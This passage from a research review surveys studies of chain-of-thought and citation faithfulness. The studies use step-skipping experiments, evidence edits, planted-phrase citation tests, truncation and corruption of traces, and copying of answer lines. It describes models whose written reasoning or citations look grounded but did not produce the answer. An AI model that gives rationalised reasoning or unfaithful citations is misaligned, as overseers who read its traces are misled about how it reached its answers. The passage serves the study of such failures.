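The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning step and the last number is the solution. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. Each model trained on two million chains.

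The researchers define two extreme ways of producing the solution:

- **Stepwise reasoning:** the model evaluates the written step, whatever the prompt contains.
- **Skip-step reasoning:** the model evaluates the prompt, whatever the written step contains.

On an ordinary chain, a stepwise model and a skip-step model give the same solution, so telling them apart requires changing the step. If it becomes 20 − 19, the stepwise model answers 1 and the skip-step model still answers 96. Wang and colleagues made random changes of this kind and counted how often the model's preferred solution stayed the same. They also used a consistency test, which compares the written chain with the correct one, but they point out that it cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation written after the fact.

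To vary the incentives, they added noise to the training chains. They set one probability for replacing a number in the prompt and another for replacing the first number in the step, and left the solution unchanged. Noise in either the prompt or the step therefore makes that part a worse guide to the solution.

With no noise, both strategies fit the data perfectly, as does any mixture of them. The invariance argument applies to the training set because nothing in the chains favors one strategy over the other. The models still learned stepwise reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simpler rules first. Stepwise reasoning is simpler here because evaluating the step takes one operation, while evaluating the prompt takes two.

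Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers made the prompts harder, the models tolerated more noise in the steps before they began to skip them. When the researchers put the simpler expression first, the models still relied on it and skipped the harder expression in between. The models' reliance on an expression depended on how easy it was to evaluate, and its position made little difference.

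Noise in the steps changed the outcome. Below a threshold that depended on the amount of prompt noise, the models remained stepwise. Above it, skip-step reasoning increased sharply. With noise in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, a single model went through several phases:

1. It learned the format of the chains.
2. It reasoned stepwise, which gave the right solution about 90% of the time.
3. It compared the prompt with the step and guessed almost at random when they disagreed.
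4. It switched to skip-step reasoning, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

By the end, the model was almost always right, and its solution no longer depended on the step. It had also learned to write steps from chains in which nine out of ten steps were correct, so most of its own steps should be correct too. Its chains with correct steps would pass an input check even though the step no longer affected the solution.

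The study also supports looking at failures. One of its consistency measures counts how often a chain with a wrong step still reaches the right solution. This measure rose past the same kind of threshold as the intervention measure. In this setting, a right solution despite a wrong step was a good indication that the model was skipping that step.

The results suggest that input checks could help by filtering training data. Rejecting every chain whose step did not follow from its prompt would remove nearly all the noise, whether it was in the step or the prompt. The remaining chains would resemble the noiseless data, on which the models learned to reason stepwise. The filter would remove the penalty for relying on the steps, though it would not reward models for doing so.

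It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The main experiments used three-layer transformers and a single reasoning step, and Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Five-layer models also ended up skipping steps when the steps were noisy, and in one comparison this happened much sooner. The random seed affected when the transitions happened and sometimes which strategy the model ended up with.

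Filtering would also leave shortcuts in place. In another experiment, the prompts had the form (a − b) × c, so the solution was 0 whenever c was 0. The models skipped the written step more often on problems with such shortcuts. A training chain with c = 0 can be correct at every step, just as a passage can support every step toward Ashby and also name Ashby last. An input check would keep both examples, and a model could learn the shortcut from either.

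## Tests that change the evidence the model cites

An input check compares the trace with the unchanged input. Researchers can also weaken or move the evidence in the input that a trace or citation refers to, and then run the model again. Evidence sensitivity is how much the answer changes when they do this.

In the lighthouse example, the trace cites the sentence "Kerrin Island belongs to Dunmore county." If someone changes the county in that sentence to Fenwick and asks the question again, a model that combines the facts should now answer Holt, while a model that takes the last town in the passage will still answer Ashby. This test therefore distinguishes the two models, which an input check cannot do.

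The test cannot distinguish a model that uses its written steps from one that works out the county seat directly from the passage. Both kinds of model read the edited passage when writing the steps and again when writing the answer, so both would answer Holt.

| How the model gets its answer | County changed in the passage | County changed only in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the written steps | Holt | Holt |
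| It combines the facts in the passage and ignores its written steps | Holt | Ashby |
| It takes the last town in the passage | Ashby | Ashby |

A shift in the answer therefore shows that the answer depends on the evidence, but not that it depends on the trace. To test whether it depends on the trace, researchers have to edit the trace itself, including any image crops the model has placed in it.

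If editing the cited evidence doesn't change the answer, the result is ambiguous, because the input may state the fact twice, the model may have learned it in training, or the edit may have failed. An answer can also change because the edit disturbed the input in some unrelated way, so a careful study includes control edits that leave the cited evidence alone.

### Better grounding without greater sensitivity

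*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured groundedness and sensitivity on the same models before and after training. Each model receives an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home." It writes a rationale and then decides whether the image conveys the message persuasively. The correct labels come from human ratings, and the study kept only images on which at least three-quarters of the raters' votes agreed.

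They compared four small vision-language models in three conditions:

- **Untrained:** the model writes a rationale because the prompt asks for one.
- **Rewarded for answers:** reinforcement learning rewards the model when its final decision is correct.
- **Trained on rationales:** the model learns to imitate rationales from a larger model of the same family, which saw the correct label before writing them. The prompts for these rationales varied, some asking about the whole scene and others about details, some for supporting evidence only and others for both sides.

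A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, decided whether the image supported each rationale's main claims. GPT-5 judged consistency, meaning whether the decision follows from the rationale alone, which is a test of sufficiency. To measure sensitivity, GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction for weakening the evidence it cited, and an image-editing model carried out the instruction. The vision-language model then received the edited image with the same message and prompt. The researchers compared the probability of its original decision before and after the edit:

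Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

Here ŷ is the original decision, I the original image, I′ the edited image and m the message. If the probability of ŷ falls from 0.80 to 0.60, Δ is 0.29. An image scores 1 if Δ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the sensitivity score is the percentage of images that score 1. Even a tiny drop counts, but requiring Δ to exceed 0.1, roughly a 10% relative drop, lowered the scores by at most 3.5 points, so few of the drops were tiny. A positive Δ can come from the direct route, because neither term of the formula includes the rationale.

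The table gives the averages over the four models, in percent.

| Condition | Groundedness | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.5 | 90.3 | 75.1 |
| Rewarded for answers | 67.6 | 91.8 | 59.2 |
| Trained on rationales | 79.3 | 99.1 | 65.7 |

Training on rationales produced text that matched the image better and led more reliably to the stated decision. But weakening the evidence it cited was less likely to lower the model's confidence.

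The average hides large differences between models. The next table compares each model before and after training on rationales. Its last column shows how often the model's confidence fell after a visible edit that was meant not to change how persuasive the image was.

| Model | Groundedness | Sensitivity | Score after irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.8 → 81.9 | 82.1 → 70.0 | 53.1 → 52.6 |
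| Phi-3.5-Vision | 67.0 → 73.6 | 75.4 → 66.5 | 51.2 → 51.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.4 → 80.4 | 63.4 → 69.3 | 54.3 → 41.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 57.7 → 81.3 | 79.5 → 57.2 | 58.9 → 41.2 |
| Average | 61.5 → 79.3 | 75.1 → 65.7 | 54.4 → 46.7 |

LLaVA's sensitivity fell the most, by 22 points, while Gemma's rose by 6. An appendix to the paper says the untrained condition had the highest sensitivity on all four models, but its figures for Gemma contradict this.

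The last column matters because an edit unrelated to the rationale should still lower the model's confidence about half the time by chance. Lee and colleagues also tried random edits, made without reference to the rationale or the message. Across all models and conditions, edits to the cited evidence scored 66.7%, compared with 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for irrelevant ones. The measure therefore reflects something about the cited evidence, but its effective baseline is near 50%.

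The fall in sensitivity also looks smaller after subtracting the control scores. Edits to the cited evidence scored about 21 points higher than irrelevant edits before training on rationales, and about 19 points higher afterwards. The gap narrowed on three models, most of all on Qwen (from 29 points to 17), but tripled on Gemma (from 9 to 28). Lee and colleagues used the controls to validate the measure and did not adjust their comparison this way. With the adjustment, the evidence for a general decline in sensitivity is weak, but there is still no sign that the large gain in groundedness brought a general gain in sensitivity.

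### How far to trust the two scores

Both scores depend on imperfect tools. Three people compared 180 original images with their edited versions. A majority agreed on 175 of them, and in 74.9% of those the edit had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction. When an edit fails, a model that relies on the cited evidence can look insensitive. If every successful edit lowered a model's confidence and half of the failed ones did too, the highest possible score would be about 87%. The results also depend on the editing model. With a different editor, Qwen's fall in sensitivity shrank from 12 points to 5.

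The groundedness judge agreed only modestly with people. The researchers first tried GPT-5, whose agreement with the majority of three human labelers was close to chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.145). GPT-6 Astra reached 0.418 with clearer guidelines and five worked examples. On 300 further rationales, it rejected 33 that people had accepted and accepted 9 of the 29 that people had rejected. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but groundedness rose on all four models, by more than 20 points on two.

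Lee and colleagues suggest that training on rationales taught the models to cite details that are true but unimportant. The larger models had instructions to describe varied evidence, so they mixed decisive details with minor ones, and the smaller models learned to do the same. In the lighthouse example, a trace might add that the seat of Fenwick is Holt. The passage supports this detail, but changing it should not affect the answer. Citing more such details would raise groundedness and lower sensitivity, even if the model produced its answers the same way as before.

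This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because sensitivity also fell when models were rewarded for correct answers and never saw the larger models' rationales. It fell in all four models, and by more on average than after training on rationales. None of the training methods rewarded sensitivity itself, and Lee and colleagues propose doing so as a next step.

Their results also show a limit on what a failed input check can reveal. No sound argument supports a wrong answer about the lighthouse, so a good judge should find a flaw in the trace. But an image can have some real features that make it persuasive and others that make it less so, and a model could defend either verdict with true observations. After training on rationales, 74% to 81% of the models' wrong decisions came with a rationale that was both grounded and consistent, compared with 72% to 83% of their correct ones.

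Rationales were also often grounded despite low sensitivity on images that split the human raters evenly. In a test with a single training run, the trained Qwen model's rationales for these images were 87% grounded, but its sensitivity was 52%, about what an irrelevant edit would produce. Gemma's figures were 77% and 51%. Lee and colleagues think such images may have no single decisive detail. They also say that their measures cannot establish that a model relied on its stated rationale.

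### Studies that link grounding to better results

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a more favorable picture of grounding in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied eight models on video questions, indoor navigation and household tasks, using software to compare the claims in each reasoning step with the footage. The step grounding rate is the average share of a step's claims that the footage supports.

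Models with higher rates kept more of their performance in unfamiliar settings, such as houses or recipes that were not in the original tests. The correlation was 0.83 across 24 combinations of model and task, and 0.68 after controlling for accuracy on familiar tasks. Size alone does not explain it, since the correlation was 0.78 among the five models with about 7 billion parameters. But the 24 combinations come from only eight models, all from 2024 or earlier.

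Better-grounded models were also more sensitive to relevant edits. Hiding or removing task-relevant objects lowered accuracy by 22.1 points for GPT-4o, the best-grounded model, and by 14.6 points for CLIP-ViL, the worst-grounded. Edits unrelated to the task lowered it by 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 6.2 points for CLIP-ViL. The other six models fell in between.

This is consistent with the persuasion study by Rahman and colleagues, which compared different models. A generally better model may both describe a scene more accurately and rely more on what matters in it. Lee and colleagues changed the same models through training and found that this could raise groundedness alone. Evidence from changing a model is more relevant than a correlation across models to someone deciding whether to add an input check or a grounding reward.

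Rahman and colleagues also found that relevant edits lowered the grounding rate more than they lowered accuracy, and interpret this as evidence that the models depend causally on their visual input. But the grounding rate would also fall if a model ignored the edit and kept describing the original scene. The drops in accuracy are better evidence of dependence, although they don't show whether the model used its written steps. The study measures what models write and does not examine their internal computation.

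*Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests whether evidence increases support for the right answer. In its main example, a boy in orange holds a blue umbrella and a woman in black holds a red one. An observation that the woman's umbrella is red should not affect the answer to a question about the boy. If the question is about the woman instead, the same observation should raise the probability of "red".

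The paper measures this with two ratios, transfer and leakage. Suppose a relevant observation raises the probability of "blue" by 20 points when the question is about the boy. Now suppose the question is about the woman and comes with an observation of her umbrella. If "red" gains 13 points, transfer is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65. If "blue" keeps 4 of its 20 extra points, leakage is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. Ideally, transfer would be 1 and leakage 0.

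In one comparison, separate software modules read details from the image and passed the same observations to several systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without these observations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64.9% of the questions correctly.

| How the system used the observations | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added them to the prompt | 70.7% | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Combined them in a trained module with few constraints | 84.6% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
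| Kept track of which object each one described (RIVET, the paper's own method) | 83.3% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The most accurate system had the lowest transfer. Its observations helped it get the original answer right, but most of their effect still favored that answer after the question and the evidence had changed. The ratios cover only problems where the observations had originally helped. This set differed between systems, but the systems ranked in the same order on the problems their sets shared.

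The paper also replaced the modules' readings with correct ones, which roughly shows what a perfect input check would achieve. Transfer rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 in the most accurate system and from 0.65 to 0.69 in RIVET. The way a system combined its observations affected transfer much more than correct readings did.

Because the question changes along with the evidence, a system might move toward "red" because of the question alone. A companion test therefore kept the question fixed and varied whether the evidence concerned the right object. RIVET responded about ten times as strongly to matching evidence as to mismatched evidence. The observations in this comparison came from outside the model, however, so the results show how evidence affects an answer but not whether a model uses reasoning it wrote itself.

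### Citations that are correct but unused

Systems that retrieve and cite documents raise the same problem in a simpler form, because each citation identifies the evidence. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, but Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Even when their citations are correct, they cannot be faithful, because the model had not seen the documents when it wrote the answer.

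Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of whether citations are faithful when a model writes them together with its answer. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

In their 2024 experiment, Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it as irrelevant text to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. A model that cites a passage merely because it contains the right words should cite the altered one.

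The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had judged the passage relevant but had not cited it before, 55% when it had cited the passage for other information, and 12% when the passage was random. Wallat and colleagues counted these cases as post-rationalization and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. However, the experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of citations that are unfaithful in ordinary use.

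### Why a control changes the estimate

Khan and Bhuyan, whose Heath Ledger example showed a citation moving to a Batman plot summary, repeated the experiment in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it hadn't cited there, ran the model again, and checked whether the matching sentence now cited that passage.

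They also added a control, which asks how often the model would have cited the passage if it had contained no planted words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The table shows why this matters. It gives their results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wallat and colleagues had also used.

| Where the words went | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Effect of planting |
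|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer had not cited | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| A passage from an unrelated question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| A passage the answer had cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |

The 84% citation rate in the last row came from how Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages, so it is not evidence that citations follow planted words. They deliberately chose passages that the answer already cited, and this row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. In the control, with nothing planted, all 69 answers cited these passages. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the control rate fell to 0 and planting raised the rate by 13 points.

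The control in the top row has to be 0 because removing the planted words restores the original input. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so it produces its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control therefore confirms the 14% without changing it.

The control therefore does not explain why Khan and Bhuyan found 14% when Wallat and colleagues had found 57% in a similar test. The studies used different models, and Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could cite the altered passage and still cite the original.

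The 2024 study also checked whether the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer, and it did in 63% to 70% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan dropped this filter because their four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted. The filter probably doesn't explain much of the gap. If the words reappeared in 60% of the new answers, the filtered rate would be only 23% even if those answers included all 52 cases in the top row.

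### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan's main question was whether training a model to answer correctly also improves its citations. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often (in percent) citations followed the planted words for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited.

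| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The paper puts the original model's rate on Wikipedia-based questions at roughly one in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia datasets is 12.9%, closer to one in eight. The rate on web text is much lower, which suggests that no single figure describes a model in general.

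The agents showed no detectable improvement. The only clear difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller ones. It also gave every model the same passages and did not let the agents search, so their citations might differ in normal use. The result is unsurprising, because a reward for the correct answer is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

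A citation that moves is harder to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the words planted from the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

The experiments also test the choice of citation more directly than the source of the answer. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have taken the name from the correct article and then chosen a citation by matching words. An unchanged citation does not show that the model used the passage, either. To test that, researchers would have to change the facts in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, which neither study did.

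### How Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite

Researchers can also study the choice of citation inside a model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, June 2026) examines what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation after a short answer. In the paper's example, the model receives a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and a question about Uganda's capital. After answering, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a period.

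They ran each question with the relevant document and again with an irrelevant one of similar structure. Then they used activation patching between the two runs and measured how far the preference for a bracket over a period moved:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the run with the irrelevant document, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

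An early part of the network marks "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but changing the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citing behavior. The model appears to detect that the document and the question mention the same entity. Many components in the middle and late layers then contribute to the decision. Disrupting a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head restored much of it.

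If the model cited the document because it took the answer from there, its internal representation of the answer should strongly influence the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found some effects at the answer's position, but it was not among the most influential positions. They conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and may happen in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

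Their attempts to control citing give this some support. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. But citing and answering are probably not completely separate, because strengthening the same components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

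The study covers one small model, mostly with a single short document. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer. The model may have taken "Kampala" from the document and then added the citation because "Uganda" matched. By Wallat and colleagues' definition, that citation would be faithful, since the document supports the statement and helped cause it. If the model had instead produced the capital from memory, the same match could lead to the same citation, but it would be unfaithful.

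## Tests that shorten or corrupt the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing the trace while keeping the input fixed. Truncation cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. Corruption inserts an error to see whether the answer reflects the error. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced both tests, calling them "early answering" and "adding mistakes".

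### One problem put through both tests

One of their examples is a percentage problem. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model has to choose the share of the population that owns at least four. Its trace runs:

1. 30% own at least one TV.
2. Of those, 24% own at least four.
3. So the share is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%.
4. The correct answer is choice D, 7.2%.

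Every step is grounded, since steps 1 and 2 repeat the question and the rest follows from them.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence in turn and ask the model for an answer. If the model picks 7.2% with no steps, it didn't need them for this question. If it picks 7.2% only when the trace includes step 3, something in the trace changed its answer.

To corrupt the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in step 2 to 20%, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. The test counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer follows from the error. An input check would have rejected the altered step, because the question gives 24%.

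Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are roughly the average chance that the answer differed from the original, across all the points where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Change in accuracy with a trace (points) | Truncation score | Corruption score |
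|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
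| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The better the model did without a trace, the less its answers depended on one. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicts this dependence less well. On LogiQA, for example, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used a simpler measure, how often the answer changes when the model reasons first. The 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets. Bentham and colleagues, who doubt this measure, suggest that larger models may already hold the knowledge that written steps would supply.

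A related measure removes one step at a time. Angdembay and colleagues give the version used in FaithCoT-Bench, for a trace of T steps and an answer a:

score = (1 ÷ T) × Σ |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

The score averages over steps, so it can be low even when one step is essential. If removing one of ten steps lowers the probability of the answer by 0.8 and removing any other step leaves it unchanged, the score is 0.08.

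### Models that copy the answer line

Step 4 of the TV trace states the answer. If the model copies that line, removing or corrupting it will change the answer in both tests, whatever role the calculation played.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this matters. Garcia took finished solutions to grade-school word problems, most of which end in a line like "The answer is 24," and changed numbers and operators in the first, middle or last third of each. Garcia then asked Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, for the answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 problems with the answer line and 300 without it.

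| Solution | Nothing corrupted | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Without the answer line | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 points with the answer line in place, but by only 4 points without it. The larger drop is therefore not good evidence that the final steps matter most. Without the line, corrupting the middle third lowered accuracy the most. The model still needed some of the solution, since it got only 6% right from the question alone, but it could probably rebuild the answer from whichever two-thirds remained intact.

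Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Correct answers | Answers matching the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | – |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 95% |

When the reasoning was corrupted, a correct answer line restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Garcia concludes that the line matters far more than the reasoning, but this depends on which rows of the results one compares. When the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the steps did affect the model's answers.

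Larger models were less likely to follow a wrong line over correct steps. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate was 59% at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. With a more strongly worded ending, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line every time. Size is not the only factor, because two other models with about 14 billion parameters followed the wrong line 30% and 48% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter model must have been using the steps, because it gave the correct answer in 94% of these conflicts but in only 30% of cases when given the question alone.

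The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it only 2% of the time. Even when Qwen 2.5-3B had written the solution itself, it followed a wrong line at the end in 69% of cases.

These results do not mean that the models had settled on an answer before they began to reason. Garcia stopped two of them after each step and asked for an answer. After one step, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on 2% of problems, compared with 56% after a full solution. Garcia calculated that, for both this model and the 7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step.

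Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies:

1. **Ask the question alone.** If the model does about as well without the trace, its resistance to errors in the trace shows little.
2. **Record where the trace states the answer.** Researchers can then repeat the test with that statement removed.
3. **Corrupt every part of the trace.** Testing only the end cannot separate copying from calculation.

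Removing the answer line also needs care. In one version, Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B flipped the sign of 94 out of 100 answers.

Garcia presents one comparison as a replication of the corruption test by Lanham and colleagues. But Lanham and colleagues used different questions and had the model rewrite everything after the error, which removed the old answer line. Their truncation test is more exposed to the problem because, as they note, the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so cutting those steps removes the answer along with any remaining calculation.

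### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also delete everything after the altered step. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed a step early, midway or late in the trace, and had the model continue. They sorted the results into three groups:

- **Bypass:** the model carries on with correct reasoning and doesn't mention the error.
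- **Self-correction:** it points out the error and recovers.
- **Error propagation:** it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

The distinction between bypass and self-correction was unreliable, because the judge model counted from 4% to 89% of recoveries as bypass, depending on its instructions. The rate of error propagation did not depend on those instructions. The table shows this rate for three models, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

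| Model | Grade-school math | Exam subjects (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on harder problem sets. Because the kind of error differed between sets, Jia and Mu also compared sets using the same kind of error. When they changed a number, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. Among exam subjects with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

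Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for almost all of the variation their statistical model explains, but their table shows that other factors matter too. Llama was about as accurate on grade-school math as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, but Llama followed 12% of the errors and Gemma followed 41%. DeepSeek's model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, rarely followed errors even on questions it often got wrong.

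Some wrong answers on hard questions may not come from following the error, because a model that barely solved a problem the first time could fail after any disturbance. Human annotators also found that the automatic labels overcounted error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% from the labels. The 24% was still higher than the figures for exam subjects (15%) and grade-school math (0%), so the direction of the effect holds.

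Jia and Mu state that they measure only the link from the trace to the answer, not whether the trace describes the model's internal computation.

Because of the difficulty effect, a trace is probably more likely to pass an input check when the model doesn't need it. On an easy question, the model can often answer directly from the input, and a fully grounded trace is also easy to write. The TV trace would pass any competent input check, yet a model that can work out 24% of 30% in one step would fail a corruption test on it. On hard questions, the trace is more likely to matter, and probably also more likely to contain an unsupported step.

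If so, the model may be less likely to have used a trace that passes the check, as in the earlier invented case where used traces had more errors. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing passes and failures only among questions that are similarly hard for that model.

### Edits that imply one correct output

Free-form reasoning often leaves it unclear what the answer should be after an edit. Somov and colleagues avoided this by choosing four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into the final answer:

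- **Grading chemistry answers:** the model marks rubric items true or false, and their weights determine the score.
- **Checking claims:** it answers yes-or-no questions, which determine the verdict.
- **Checking statements against a table:** it writes a database query whose result confirms or refutes the statement.
- **Predicting a program's output:** it tracks the value of each variable, which determines the output.

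Suppose a student's answer satisfies two rubric items worth 3 and 2 points. If someone marks the 2-point item false, the score should fall from 5 to 3, the only score that follows from the edited rubric. A person or an automated check might also correct structures like this in practice.

Somov and colleagues checked whether each of 12 models gave an answer that followed from its own intermediate work, then edited the work and checked again. The table gives averages over all 12 models and shows the largest, Qwen3-235B, separately.

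| Task | Answer fits the original work | Answer fits before and after the edit | Qwen3-235B on the same two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% | 83% → 70% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 46% | 45% → 10% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 22% | 66% → 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 23% | 74% → 16% |

Agreement between the intermediate work and the answer therefore poorly predicted whether the answer would follow an edit to that work. The gap between agreement and following edits was largest on tasks the model could do without the intermediate work. The models judged 82% of claims correctly with no sub-questions, and a capable model can often compute a program's output from the code. Grading was harder to do without the rubric, and the strongest models followed the edited rubric fairly well.

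The figure after the edit can never exceed the one before it, because the model must be consistent both times to count. The later figure would also be lower for a model that tried to use the rubric but sometimes added up the points wrongly. To separate the two explanations, the researchers let models pass their work to a program that applied the rule. In most cases, this cut the gap between the two figures to less than 3 percentage points.

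Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. On the programming task, however, they think the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace and computing the output from the code. The tool result also has a simpler explanation, which is that when a program computes the answer from the structure, the model only has to copy the structure correctly, so the answer depends on the structure by design.

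Telling models to trust the edited work over the input had mixed effects. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest wording of this instruction raised the before-and-after score from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claims.

Training worked better on some tasks than others. The researchers rewarded answers that followed the edited work over those that followed the original, which raised Qwen3-8B's grading score to 73%. On claims, the same training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% and the agreement between its answers and its own work from 72% to 93%. But its before-and-after score slipped from 31% to 29%, so the model did not rely more on the work it showed.

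*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, links trace edits directly to grounding. It concerns agents that use software tools to gather evidence and then answer. The design keeps the evidence fixed and compares answers given with a visible trace, with an edited trace and with no trace. The outcome is whether the evidence supports the final answer:

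effect = P(answer supported | original trace) − P(answer supported | edited trace or none)

If editing the trace has almost no effect on whether the answer is grounded, that would suggest the answer's grounding doesn't depend on the visible steps, even if every step is grounded. A large effect would mean that the steps influence whether the answer is grounded. The measure can miss some dependence, because an edited trace might move the agent from one grounded answer to another.

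*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) has models answer questions by working through fixed steps when a retrieved document may conflict with what they already know. Inserting mistakes into these steps cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative fall of 64%. The effect on three Claude models was much smaller, ranging from a relative rise of 3% to a relative fall of 7%, although the stepwise method had improved their accuracy.

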